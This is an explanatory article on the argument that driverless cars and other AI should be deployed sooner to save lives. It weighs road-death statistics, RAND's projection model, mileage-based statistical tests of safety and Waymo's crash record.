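# Predicted lives saved and the risks accepted in deploying AI

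## What is the argument from lives saved?

The argument from lives saved is the claim that governments should permit a technology sooner, or regulate it less, because delay would allow preventable deaths. Patients' groups have long made this argument about new drugs. Since the mid-2010s, companies, commentators and some officials have made it about artificial intelligence, most often about driverless cars and more recently also medical software.

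In December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin made the argument from lives saved for robotaxis, or driverless taxis, in the New York Times. More than 39,000 Americans had died in crashes the year before, and Slotkin saw a "public health imperative" to get more of these cars onto the road quickly. Most of the American debate is about Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, because it has the most driving to study. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, reprinted the comparison Slotkin's essay relies on. Medical researchers sometimes end a trial early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep anyone on the placebo, and Slotkin thought driverless cars had reached that point.

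David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, replied in Bloomberg on January 6, 2026, with *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). He took the enthusiasts to imply that rules which hinder driverless cars are "effectively killing people", and he disagreed. He argued that the crash records do not yet show fewer deaths, that robotaxis may add enough driving to cancel a safety gain per mile, and that there are cheaper ways to make roads safer.

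### The steps

Slotkin and Zipper both think that far too many people die on American roads. To see where they part, it helps to write the argument out:

1. The present death toll is large.
2. The AI would prevent a stated share of those deaths.
3. Caution (testing requirements, permits, bans) delays the AI.
4. A death that delay allows counts the same as a death that the AI causes.
5. So caution needs to save more lives than it costs.

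Official statistics establish step 1. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which raises several questions: how people project the savings, how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill fewer people, what the crash records show so far, and whether medical AI has prevented deaths in trials.

Step 3 does not always hold, because a permit that arrives a year late causes no extra deaths if the company had no cars ready to use it. Some rules clearly do restrict deployment. *Unleash the robotaxi revolution* (The Economist, 2025) notes that New York's taxi commission prohibits driverless cars in paid service. But the same article puts the price of a Waymo car at around $150,000 and adds that mapping may cost too much in small cities, so much of the delay has causes other than regulation. Estimating how many deaths a year's regulatory delay causes requires separating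 it from delay due to these expenses.

Step 4 is a moral claim, and crash statistics have no bearing on it. Many people think it is worse to release a machine that kills someone than to hold back one that would have saved someone. Whether a net saving of lives justifies the risk depends largely on whether they are right. Step 5 follows from the other steps only if deaths are all that matters. How road and health regulators weigh risks and benefits, and whether a promise of saved lives changes the risk that people will accept, can show what else matters. It is harder still to judge whether the argument extends to advanced AI as a whole, since step 5 needs some estimate of the deaths that the technology might cause.

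Zipper's point about cheaper remedies, such as lower speeds or better streets, concerns options that the five steps leave out and isn't an objection to any of the steps. He grants that cities can pursue several remedies at once, so his point is a reason not to make robotaxis the priority in road safety, but a much weaker reason to ban them. He also worries, though, that politicians will use the promise of robotaxis as an excuse to put off everything else.

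### How many people die on the roads

The US figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 39,254 deaths for 2024 and an estimated 36,640 for 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles travelled. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimated 16,750 deaths for January to June 2026, 2.5% fewer than in the same months of 2025, and a rate of 1.02.

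These numbers are still enormous, and Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* fairly calls human driving "a mass-casualty system we have normalized". But annual deaths fell by about 6,600 between 2021, the recent peak, and 2025. Robotaxis can have contributed almost nothing to that decline, because all the miles Waymo has ever driven come to less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year. The toll in step 1 changes for other reasons, so any estimate that multiplies it by a percentage depends on which year's toll is used.

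WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) reports 1.16 million road deaths worldwide in 2025. (The 21% is the fall in the death rate since 2011.) The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation has a higher estimate of 1.34 million for 2023, according to Health Policy Watch. Advocates of driverless cars often cite the world total, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many lives the cars would save, because more than half of the dead were not in a car and nearly a third were motorcyclists. A driverless car might well spare a pedestrian whom a human driver would have hit, but it would not save a motorcyclist who skids off a road where no robotaxi operates.

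### Projections, benchmarks and two kinds of mistake

A projection estimates how many deaths a technology would prevent in future, based on a model or an assumption rather than observed outcomes. *Please let the robots have this one*, an article in The Argument against city bans on driverless cars, gives a very simple one: cutting US road deaths by 80% would save more than 31,000 lives a year. The 80% matches Waymo's reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. The arithmetic is correct (80% of 39,254 is 31,403), but theyearly saving assumes that deaths would fall in the same proportion as serious crashes, that a result from a few cities would hold on every road in the country, and that machines would do all the driving. It also depends on the baseline year, and falls to about 29,300 with the 2025 death toll even if the cars' safety is unchanged.

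A measured effect is an observed difference between the machine's record and that of people. For deaths, there is very little to observe. *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn’t Human*, a 2026 article from NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, puts Waymo's total at 220.6 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car). At the 2025 national rate, ordinary traffic would produce about two and a half deaths over that distance. The national rate is only a rough guide to city streets, but it is good enough to show that Waymo can have prevented fewer than ten deaths so far, while the projection is for tens of thousands a year. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the measured effects on injuries are based on more data.

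Both kinds of number need a human benchmark, the crash or error rate of people doing the same task. Waymo bases its benchmark on crashes that police recorded in California, Arizona and Texas, adjusted for type of vehicle and road. The adjustment matters because the plain national average includes old cars, drunk drivers and fast rural roads, so a sober person driving a new car in a city could beat it without any automation. One check is to see how much of the gap remains against a harder benchmark. The reinsurer Swiss Re did this with insurance claims and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of modern cars with automatic braking and lane-keeping.

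The benchmark also changes. In 2021, there were 1.38 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. A car designed to halve that rate, to 0.69, would be only about a third safer than traffic in the first half of 2026.

The cost of delay is the number of deaths that occur because a technology arrives later than it could have. In its barest form, the cost of one year is

annual deaths × share of driving the machine would have done × cut in deaths per mile.

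A machine that cut the death rate by 80% would have prevented about 29,300 deaths in 2025 if it had done all the driving, and about 290 if it had done 1% of it. People who argue over how much safer the machine is often overlook its share of the driving, which can change the number of lives saved a hundredfold.

Regulators who have to decide before the evidence is complete can make two errors. They can accept a system as safer when it is not (a false approval), or reject one as unproven when it is safer (a false refusal). Slotkin warns of false refusal by comparing the public to patients in a drug trial who are still on the placebo. Schneier also cites the opposite comparison, made by someone who co-wrote the book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, that if a trial of a new drug had led to as many deaths as tests of automated vehicles have, someone would surely have halted it.

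Schneier finds both arguments compelling, but each leaves out part of how a trial works. The people who monitor a trial compare deaths among patients on the drug with deaths among patients who are not, so they can't decide whether to stop from a count of deaths on one side, which is all the *Green Book* author offers. Slotkin does have a comparison, but trials that stop early for benefit normally assign patients at random and fix the stopping rule in advance, and nobody assigned Waymo's passengers or streets at random. The robotaxi figures are therefore weaker evidence than his analogy assumes, at least for deaths.

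### The modest version and the strong version

Some people who apply this argument to driving claim only that regulators should not demand perfection, because a self-driving vehicle that kills fewer people than human drivers do is worth having even though it still kills some. Others make the stronger claim that regulation delaying these vehicles causes deaths, and that those who impose it are to blame.

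Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, gave the best-known official statement of the modest version on July 20, 2016, three weeks after news of a fatal crash in a Tesla running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. "We also can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect," he told an industry symposium, in NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016). He then said, in a part that people who quote that line tend to leave out, that "equivalency is not good enough" and that driverless cars would need to be much safer than human drivers. A month earlier he had said, "We need to start with two times better," as Bloomberg (2016) reported. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), which projected that early introduction could save hundreds of thousands of lives, echoed Rosekind's line and, like him, did not recommend release at the first sign of an advantage.

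Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, published his own version of the argument on the same day as Rosekind's speech. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) wrote that it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" of Autopilot. His claim was more limited than the strong version of the argument. He was referring to Autopilot "when used correctly", and he condemned delay motivated by fear of bad press or legal liability, not by doubt about safety. He expected regulators around the world to want about 6 billion miles of evidence for full self-driving, and he did not object. His evidence for Autopilot was weak, however. He compared it with a national average of one death per 89 million miles when Autopilot had driven less than twice that distance, so one death more or less would have changed the comparison substantially.

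In October 2025, The Economist moved between the two. It argued that robotaxis have fewer accidents than human drivers and so "are almost certainly saving lives", and that safety rules across the West "are standing in the way of progress". But it also thought regulators were right to require testing, and it asked them to make pilot projects easier. "Almost certainly" is too confident, because ordinary traffic would produce only one or two deaths over the 127 million miles that Zipper, writing three months later, gave as Waymo's total.

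The strong version appears in its purest form in venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023, which covers AI of every kind. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and he called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder". He included car crashes among the causes of death, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*. His firm, a16z, has since used Slotkin's trial comparison under the heading "What are we waiting for?"

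The versions differ in who has to prove what. Rosekind left it to the manufacturer to show that the car is much safer. Andreessen takes the benefit as given, so the regulator has to justify every month of waiting. It is easy to switch from one version to the other without noticing, as NetChoice does within a single article. One heading, "We Should Advance Safety, Not Seek Perfection", fits Rosekind's version, but in the closing paragraph NetChoice tells states that if they answer "proven safety" with more caution, they are choosing how many crashes to accept. There is good evidence for "proven" safety on injuries. On deaths, Waymo's own director of safety research, Trent Victor, told Zipper that there was "not yet sufficient mileage" to draw statistical conclusions.

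## How are the road deaths that driverless cars would prevent projected?

The simplest projection multiplies the number of people who die on the roads each year by the share of crashes caused by human error. American advocates usually put that share at 94%. SAFE (2021), which advocates the rapid deployment of driverless cars, wrote that they could "substantially reduce" the 94% of collisions that come from human error or choice, and that these collisions kill 38,000 Americans a year. Since 38,000 was roughly the whole annual toll, the multiplication gives about 35,700 lives. The same reasoning appears in academic papers. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a study of public attitudes in Britain and Japan, cites human error in 90–95% of crashes and, within a few sentences, a saving of 30,000 American lives a year.

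For some time NHTSA itself argued this way. It wrote on a web page that Vice quoted that the life-saving potential of automated vehicles is "rooted in one critical and tragic fact", namely that human error accounts for 94% of serious crashes.

### Where the 94% comes from

The number comes from a survey that NHTSA ran from July 2005 to December 2007. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, which NHTSA weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash, they normally chose one "critical reason". NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) defines this as the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact, often the last in a chain of failures. Investigators assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, give or take 2.2 points, and to the vehicle and the environment in about 2% each. The reason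 was unknown in the remaining 2%. Investigators checked vehicles for faults only from the outside, so they may have missed internal ones.

The critical reason for a crash is the last failure in the chain of events leading to it, and that failure is usually the driver's, whatever came before it. Zipper gave the example of a driver who speeds into a foggy intersection. The fog hides the danger, the road layout does nothing to slow him down, and the weight of his SUV makes the impact worse, but the critical reason is still assigned to the driver. NHTSA warned readers against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

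While Elaine Chao was transportation secretary, her department and state agencies dropped the caveat and said that human error caused "94% of serious crashes", often when promoting automated vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (the federal agency that investigates transport accidents), called the claim inaccurate and "dangerous". She said it "relieves everybody else of responsibility", including the people who design roads and vehicles. NHTSA removed the number from its materials days later, Streetsblog (2022) reported.

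The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, has defended the substance of the claim. It cites a 1977 study for NHTSA that found human error was a definite cause of at least 64% of accidents and a probable cause of 90–93%. It also says the driver in Zipper's foggy intersection example was still partly to blame, because he was going 15 miles per hour over the limit in bad weather. This reply is fair. Human error does play a part in most crashes, and Homendy objected mainly to the number's effect on road policy.

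Even if human error caused every one of those crashes, removing the human prevents a crash only if the machine avoids that error and makes no fatal error of its own. The projection does not account for the machine's errors. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, made this point to Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023). He granted that computers do not drink and drive, but said they are "notoriously brittle" when they meet something their training left out, and he called lower death rates "an aspirational goal, not a certainty". The projection also multiplies deaths by a figure from a survey of crashes in which a tow truck and an ambulance came, most of which killed nobody.

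### What better eyes alone would prevent

In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, went back to more than 5,000 case files from the same survey. Its researchers asked how many of the crashes would still happen if every car drove itself but took the same risks that people take. Where NHTSA's investigators had picked one reason per crash, the IIHS team sorted all the driver's mistakes into five groups:

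- sensing and perceiving (distraction, blocked views, noticing a hazard too late)
- predicting (misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed)
- planning and deciding (speeding, aggressive driving, following too closely)
- execution (a wrong or clumsy evasive manoeuvre)
- incapacitation (alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep)

*Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (IIHS, 2020) estimates that self-driving cars would prevent about a third of crashes. It assumes they would prevent those caused only by perception errors (23%) and those in which the driver was incapacitated (10%). Preventing even that third would require sensors that work perfectly and systems that never malfunction. In the other two-thirds, the driver made another kind of mistake, instead of or in addition to these, so noticing the hazard would not have been enough. IIHS gives the example of the Uber test car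 that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The system struggled at first to identify her, and once it had, it still failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

The IIHS estimate of one-third is for driverless cars that drive "too much like people", though it is often misquoted as the most that driverless cars could achieve. IIHS researchers said that companies could avoid more crashes by programming cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group of self-driving companies and researchers, made a similar argument in reply and put the avoidable share at 72%, according to Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020). The Reason Foundation uses the IIHS method but assumes that the cars will obey traffic laws, and gets more than 70%. The disagreement is about whether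 companies will sell cars that don't speed even when the passenger is late, and IIHS did not assume they would.

Waymo's results suggest that a robotaxi company, at least, can. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) cites the company's report of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure comes from a few cities and isn't a share of all the crashes in the country, so it can't simply replace the 33% or the 72%. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that driverless cars couldn't prevent two-thirds of crashes.

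Projections vary widely with the share of crashes that driverless cars are assumed to prevent. If they did all the driving, and the toll without them stayed at the 2025 level of 36,640 deaths, they would save about 34,400 lives a year at 94%, 26,400 at 72% and 12,100 at 33%. The lowest projection may be too low, because drunk driving is more common in fatal crashes than in ordinary ones.

### RAND's model

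All of these figures are for a future in which driverless cars have already replaced human drivers. They leave out how long that would take and how safe the first cars would be. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, two researchers at RAND, built a model that includes both, and it has become the main source for the claim that waiting to deploy driverless cars leads to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths.

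The model has eight variables, all of which the user sets. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe them, they include how fast driving would grow in a future without driverless cars and how much safer ordinary cars would become. The others concern the driverless cars: when they arrive, how widely they spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first, how safe they become, and whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought. From these choices the model works out two death tolls for each year, one with driverless cars and one without. In simplified form,

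lives saved = deaths without driverless cars − (human-driven miles × human death rate + driverless miles × driverless death rate).

Adding up the years gives the total. The user guesses how quickly the cars will spread and improve, and the model works out what follows. Kalra and Groves state that it does not predict either rate.

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* uses 500 scenarios to compare allowing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over roughly 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions, and waiting at best saved about as many. Over 30 years, the 10% policy saved more lives in every combination of conditions tested, in many cases over half a million more.

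RAND illustrated the result with a pair of scenarios:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than the average human | about 90% better |
| Cars become about 90% safer | by 2035 | by 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | after 40 years (2060) | after 30 years (2070) |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

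The late cars spread faster, since buyers trust them more, but not fast enough to make up for a start 20 years later.

Nearly all the lives saved by early introduction are saved by cars that are already 90% safer than human drivers and have had a long head start in replacing them. Cars that are only 10% safer save relatively few, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Suppose that the driverless share of miles rises in a straight line, that 37,000 people a year would die without the cars (about the 2016 toll), and that the early cars improve steadily from 10% to 90% safer between 2020 and 2035. Early introduction then saves about 810,000 lives by 2070, and late introduction about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, whose scenarios allow for growing travel, but the ratio is close to RAND's. Only about 53,000 of the 810,000 lives are saved before 2035.

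*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* reports RAND as finding that cars introduced at 10% safer than human drivers could avert about 600,000 American deaths over 35 years. If the cars stayed only 10% safer, they would prevent about 130,000, even if they did all the country's driving throughout that period. The rest has to come from later improvement, which is left out when other people cite the study.

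### What the result depends on

The case for introducing the cars early depends on whether they would improve because people use them. RAND argues that the software learns from the situations it meets, and that small test fleets meet too few of them. Kalra compared the cars to new human drivers, whom the law allows on the road at a fairly low standard because they can't become good drivers anywhere else. In the simplified version of the projection, early cars that never got beyond 10% safer would save only about 93,000 lives by 2070, less than a quarter of the number saved by waiting. They would have to become at least 44% safer by 2035 for early introduction to save more lives than waiting.

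Koopman doubts that driverless cars will improve automatically. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* he imagines a city where every car drives like an 18-year-old. Human 18-year-olds mature within a few years and are a small part of traffic, but a fleet of cars might stay at that level for a long time, and a recall system that looks for specific defects would put little pressure on the manufacturer to do better. The Reason Foundation expects regulators and trial lawyers to force cars that crash more than human-driven ones off the market. That would not push manufacturers to improve a car that is already 10% safer than human drivers towards 90% safer, and RAND's total depends on that improvement.

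The model's result also depends on the assumption that driverless cars improve slowly unless they are widely deployed. Kalra and Groves accepted that the policies would save about the same number of lives if the cars could improve rapidly without wide deployment, but they called this implausible. Waymo has since come closer to doing this than they expected. It reported its 91% reduction, about the level of safety that RAND called nearly perfect, after driving far less than 1% of the country's miles. However, nobody knows whether the 91% would hold for deaths or on rural roads in winter. Waymo also learned in ordinary traffic on public roads, so its record is no evidence for keeping cars off the road until they are excellent. It does suggest that a company can make its cars much safer with a small fleet in a few places, which is an option between the two scenarios in RAND's illustration.

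A 10% policy also requires showing that a car is 10% safer. "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety," Kalra said in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*. RAND's earlier study, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, had found that demonstrating safety through test driving could take hundreds of millions of miles, or hundreds of billions. Three years after the model came out, an article in Issues in Science and Technology (2020) still found "no standard way to define safety" for these vehicles. Koopman adds that a software update can undo a safety margin already measured.

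*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) argued that the real test of the cars' safety is wide use, because a large fleet would settle within weeks a question that a small one could not settle in years, and that overly strict standards might prevent this test from ever happening. This may be true, but the regulator would then have to approve the cars before knowing whether they meet the 10% standard.

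In the simplified version, the first cars' safety margin over human drivers has little effect on the total. If those cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers and still became 90% safer by 2035, early introduction would save about 5,500 fewer lives out of 810,000. An error in the margin therefore hardly weakens the case for early introduction, provided the cars improve on schedule. The same arithmetic would also support releasing cars known to be more dangerous than human drivers. Kalra and Groves did not recommend that, and anyone who finds it unacceptable must be relying on something besides the total number of deaths.

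The two scenarios also assume that no crash turns the public against the cars. Groves worried that if people weren't ready for the first deaths, the whole technology might "get put on ice for 20 years". RAND's late scenario has the same 20-year delay, so a freeze of that length soon after introduction would lose about as many lives as the strict policy does. Kalra concluded that the right threshold is "probably somewhere in between" just better than average and nearly perfect. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the full study's similar conclusion that a "middle ground" on safety requirements may save the most lives. This is noticeably weaker than the result people cite the study for, that the 10% policy saves more lives in every long-term case. The model can't help find the middle ground if it can't represent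 a backlash. Groves acknowledged that it also leaves out hacking.

Outside reactions at the time were similarly divided. In HealthDay's *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017), Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative", while Christopher Morrison, an injury researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the statistical arguments "make good sense". Both can be right, because the arithmetic is sound but the inputs are guesses. RAND itself calls the forces behind those inputs "deeply uncertain" on the page for its *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Scenario Explorer* (2017), an online tool that lets anyone change the assumptions.

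RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. It said that neither he nor the companies influenced the work, which was peer reviewed and funded by RAND from gifts and its own income. The tie is relevant, but it would be more worrying if the result came from private data. Here anyone can see the assumptions, some of which are weak regardless of who chose them.

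### What had happened by 2026

Some forecasts from the 2010s were much too early. In a 2015 article cited by the Reason Foundation, the journalist Kevin Roose thought that human driving could be a crime by 2020 and that the switch to driverless cars would save thousands of American lives. Experts at a 2014 research conference on automated vehicles were more cautious. Their median forecast for the arrival of fully automated taxis was 2030, and Waymo introduced them in a few cities before then. That is still far from automating most of the country's driving, and later forecasts for widespread sale and adoption start at 2035, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Innovation Highway Report*.

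Projections of lives saved tended to overlook the delay before driverless cars become widespread. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on the governance of autonomous vehicles, cites estimates of tens of thousands of American lives saved a year, and a separate forecast of 585,000 lives that depends on when the cars become widespread. In RAND's early scenario, people would start buying driverless cars in 2020. If adoption had followed a straight line, the cars would have been doing 12% of American driving by the start of 2026 and would have saved about 4,000 lives by then. RAND's own curve probably implied fewer, because adoption usually starts more slowly than that. Waymo's share of American driving is still negligible, and it cannot have prevented as many as ten deaths. Road deaths nationwide were a little over 37,000 in 2016 and about 36,600 in 2025.

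None of this refutes the model, since Kalra and Groves never claimed to predict adoption, but it is evidence against blaming the shortfall on caution. In RAND's late scenario, the cars arrive 20 years later because regulations require them to be almost perfect. The United States never had such a rule. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that no existing regulation impeded the development of safe driverless cars and that companies could choose whichever state had favourable laws. The Reason Foundation does identify one federal limit that matters, a cap of 2,500 exemptions a year for vehicles that don't meet design standards, which in its view rules out unconventional designs at scale. The cap doesn't apply to cars that meet the standards, so it can't account for most of the delay.

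The early scenario therefore greatly overestimated how fast the cars would spread and, if Waymo's injury record is a guide, underestimated how safe the first ones would be. The first error has a much larger effect on the total. In the simplified version, making the cars 90% safer from the first day in 2020 adds about 22,000 to the 810,000 lives saved. If those safer cars start to spread ten years later, in 2030, the total by 2070 falls to about 530,000.

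## How many miles would show that driverless cars kill fewer people?

Counting deaths is the obvious way to check whether a fleet meets a 10% standard, or any other, but deaths are rare for the distance driven. NHTSA estimates that Americans drove about 91 million miles for each death in 2025. A small fleet could therefore be far more dangerous than ordinary traffic and still go years without killing anyone. Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by the end of 2015, but most groups of human drivers would also cover that distance without one. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough.

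### The minimum distance

They began with the easiest case, a fleet that never has a fatal crash. Let R be the probability of driving one mile without a death. At the human rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, R is 0.9999999891. If each mile is independent of the others, the probability of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ. A fleet that is no safer than human drivers could therefore reach n miles with a clean record by luck, with probability Rⁿ. For a confidence level C, that probability must be no higher than 1 − C:

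Rⁿ = 1 − C, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(R) is −0.0000000109, so n is 275 million miles, about three times the average distance between deaths. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, n is 64 million miles.

Even cars 80% safer than human drivers would have a 45% chance of failing this test, with at least one death in 275 million miles. Each death means the fleet must drive further. *How Safe Is Tesla Autopilot*, a 2016 post on Koopman's blog, gives the distances required for a human rate of one death per 94 million miles. The fleet needs 282 million miles if nobody dies, 446 million with one death and 592 million with two.

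### Measuring a difference

A clean record only puts a ceiling on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself, a fleet has to drive far enough for a good number of people to die. A count of x random events typically varies by about √x, so 100 deaths give an error of around 10%. Kalra and Paddock turn this into a formula for the distance,

n = (1.96 / δ)² / λ,

where λ is the fleet's death rate per mile, δ is the error allowed and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of 1.09 to within 20% takes 96 deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles.

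Their last calculation is the one that matters most for regulation, because it asks how far a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. A 95% confidence level limits the chance of a false approval to 5% for a fleet that only equals human drivers. The chance of a false refusal depends on statistical power, which is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size. At 80% power, a fleet that really is that much safer still fails one time in five. With H for the human death rate, the distance is

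n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²,

where 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.842 from the 80% power. For a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, λ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and n is just over 11 billion miles. Dropping the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion, but the fleet would then have only a 50% chance of passing. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and more than 500 years to cover 11 billion.

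The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so the distance depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. For large improvements the formula gives much shorter distances, but it also stops being reliable. It approximates the number of deaths with a normal (bell-shaped) curve, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when they expect more than 30 failures. With fewer deaths, the right tool is an exact test based on the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of rare, independent events. The two methods compare as follows, for 95% confidence and at least 80% power:

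| True reduction in the death rate | Normal approximation | Exact Poisson test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 billion miles | 13 billion miles |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 180 million | 580 million |
| 90% | 70 million | 440 million |

The 180 million in the third row can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would fail the test. A fleet that was 80% safer than human drivers would average 0.39 deaths over 180 million miles, but a fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would still have a 14% chance of no deaths, well above the 5% that the test allows.

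The exact test counts whole deaths, so a fleet would pass if it had two or fewer over 578 million miles. Human drivers would average 6.3 deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of passing. A fleet that was 80% safer would average 1.26 deaths and have an 87% chance of passing. A shorter test that allowed only one death would take 435 million miles, but the safer fleet's chance of passing, which is the test's power, would fall to 75%.

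Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, made the same criticism of the normal curve and concluded that validating a fleet typically takes millions of miles rather than billions. The exception was Sweden, where human drivers have so few fatal crashes that it would take 1.9 billion miles. Young was testing for "Vision Zero", the goal of eliminating fatal crashes, which is very demanding for a car that shares the road with people because other drivers will sometimes crash into it.

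Driving still can't establish a small improvement in safety, but establishing a large one is now much more feasible, even though RAND's study is often cited as proof that driving can't establish safety at all. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, 144 million of them in the previous nine months. At that pace it would reach 580 million in early 2028 and 2 billion in about nine years, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years. However, Kalra and Paddock were asking about tests before the cars go on sale, and Waymo drove most of these miles as a commercial service.

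### Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles

By September 2025, Waymo had driven 127 million miles, and its cars had been in two fatal crashes. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, on September 14, 2025. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025), a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo, which the company said was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit and killed the motorcyclist, and its driver fled.

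Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's miles by the deaths, which gives one death per 63.5 million miles. American drivers average about one per 80 million, so Waymo is more dangerous than the average driver on this measure. Raifman told Zipper that this method was "the most accurate measure of safety that we have". He also agreed that Waymo had not driven far enough for a clear conclusion, which people who repeat his comparison should mention.

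Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo's rate is above or below the human one. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or from 0.242 to 7.22 expected crashes over the distance driven. At the lower rate, two or more fatal crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate, two or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The human death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, so the interval extends from more than 80% below the human rate to about five times that rate.

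The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, objects that Raifman uses miles per death for human drivers but miles per involvement in a fatal crash for Waymo, which makes Waymo look worse. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, there has been one death in 200,000 miles, but each car has been in a fatal crash after 100,000. The Argument calculates that human drivers are involved in a fatal crash every 56 million miles, which puts Waymo slightly ahead. The objection is correct, but as The Argument acknowledges, the new comparison is just as uncertain as the old one.

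In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash, whoever was to blame. Waymo's share is a third of a death for the three-vehicle crash in Tempe and a seventh for the seven-vehicle crash in San Francisco, or 0.47 in total. Koopman called this roughly comparable to a human figure of 0.63 to 0.7. But 0.63 is the probability that human drivers have at least one fatal crash in 100 million miles, and 0.47 should be compared with the expected number of deaths with human drivers. At one death per 80 million miles, that number is 1.6 for 127 million miles. By Koopman's own method, then, Waymo's share was less than a third of the human one, though he is right that there is far too little data to trust any such ratio.

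Zipper reports that Koopman estimates a clear comparison will be possible at around 2 billion miles. In an earlier interview, the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, he estimated about a billion. The exact test suggests that 2 billion is reasonable if the cars halve the death rate, but too high if they cut it by 80%.

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it accepts that it has too few miles to draw a conclusion from them. It includes them in its count of serious-injury-or-worse crashes. Its figures through June 2026 (95% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, or 55 fewer) imply three in all. So at most three were fatal, unless Waymo has left one out because it could not get the police report. Three fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would give an interval of 0.23 to 3.2 per 100 million. The human rate is about 1.8 by The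 Argument's calculation. That is within the interval, so doubling the distance has not settled whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

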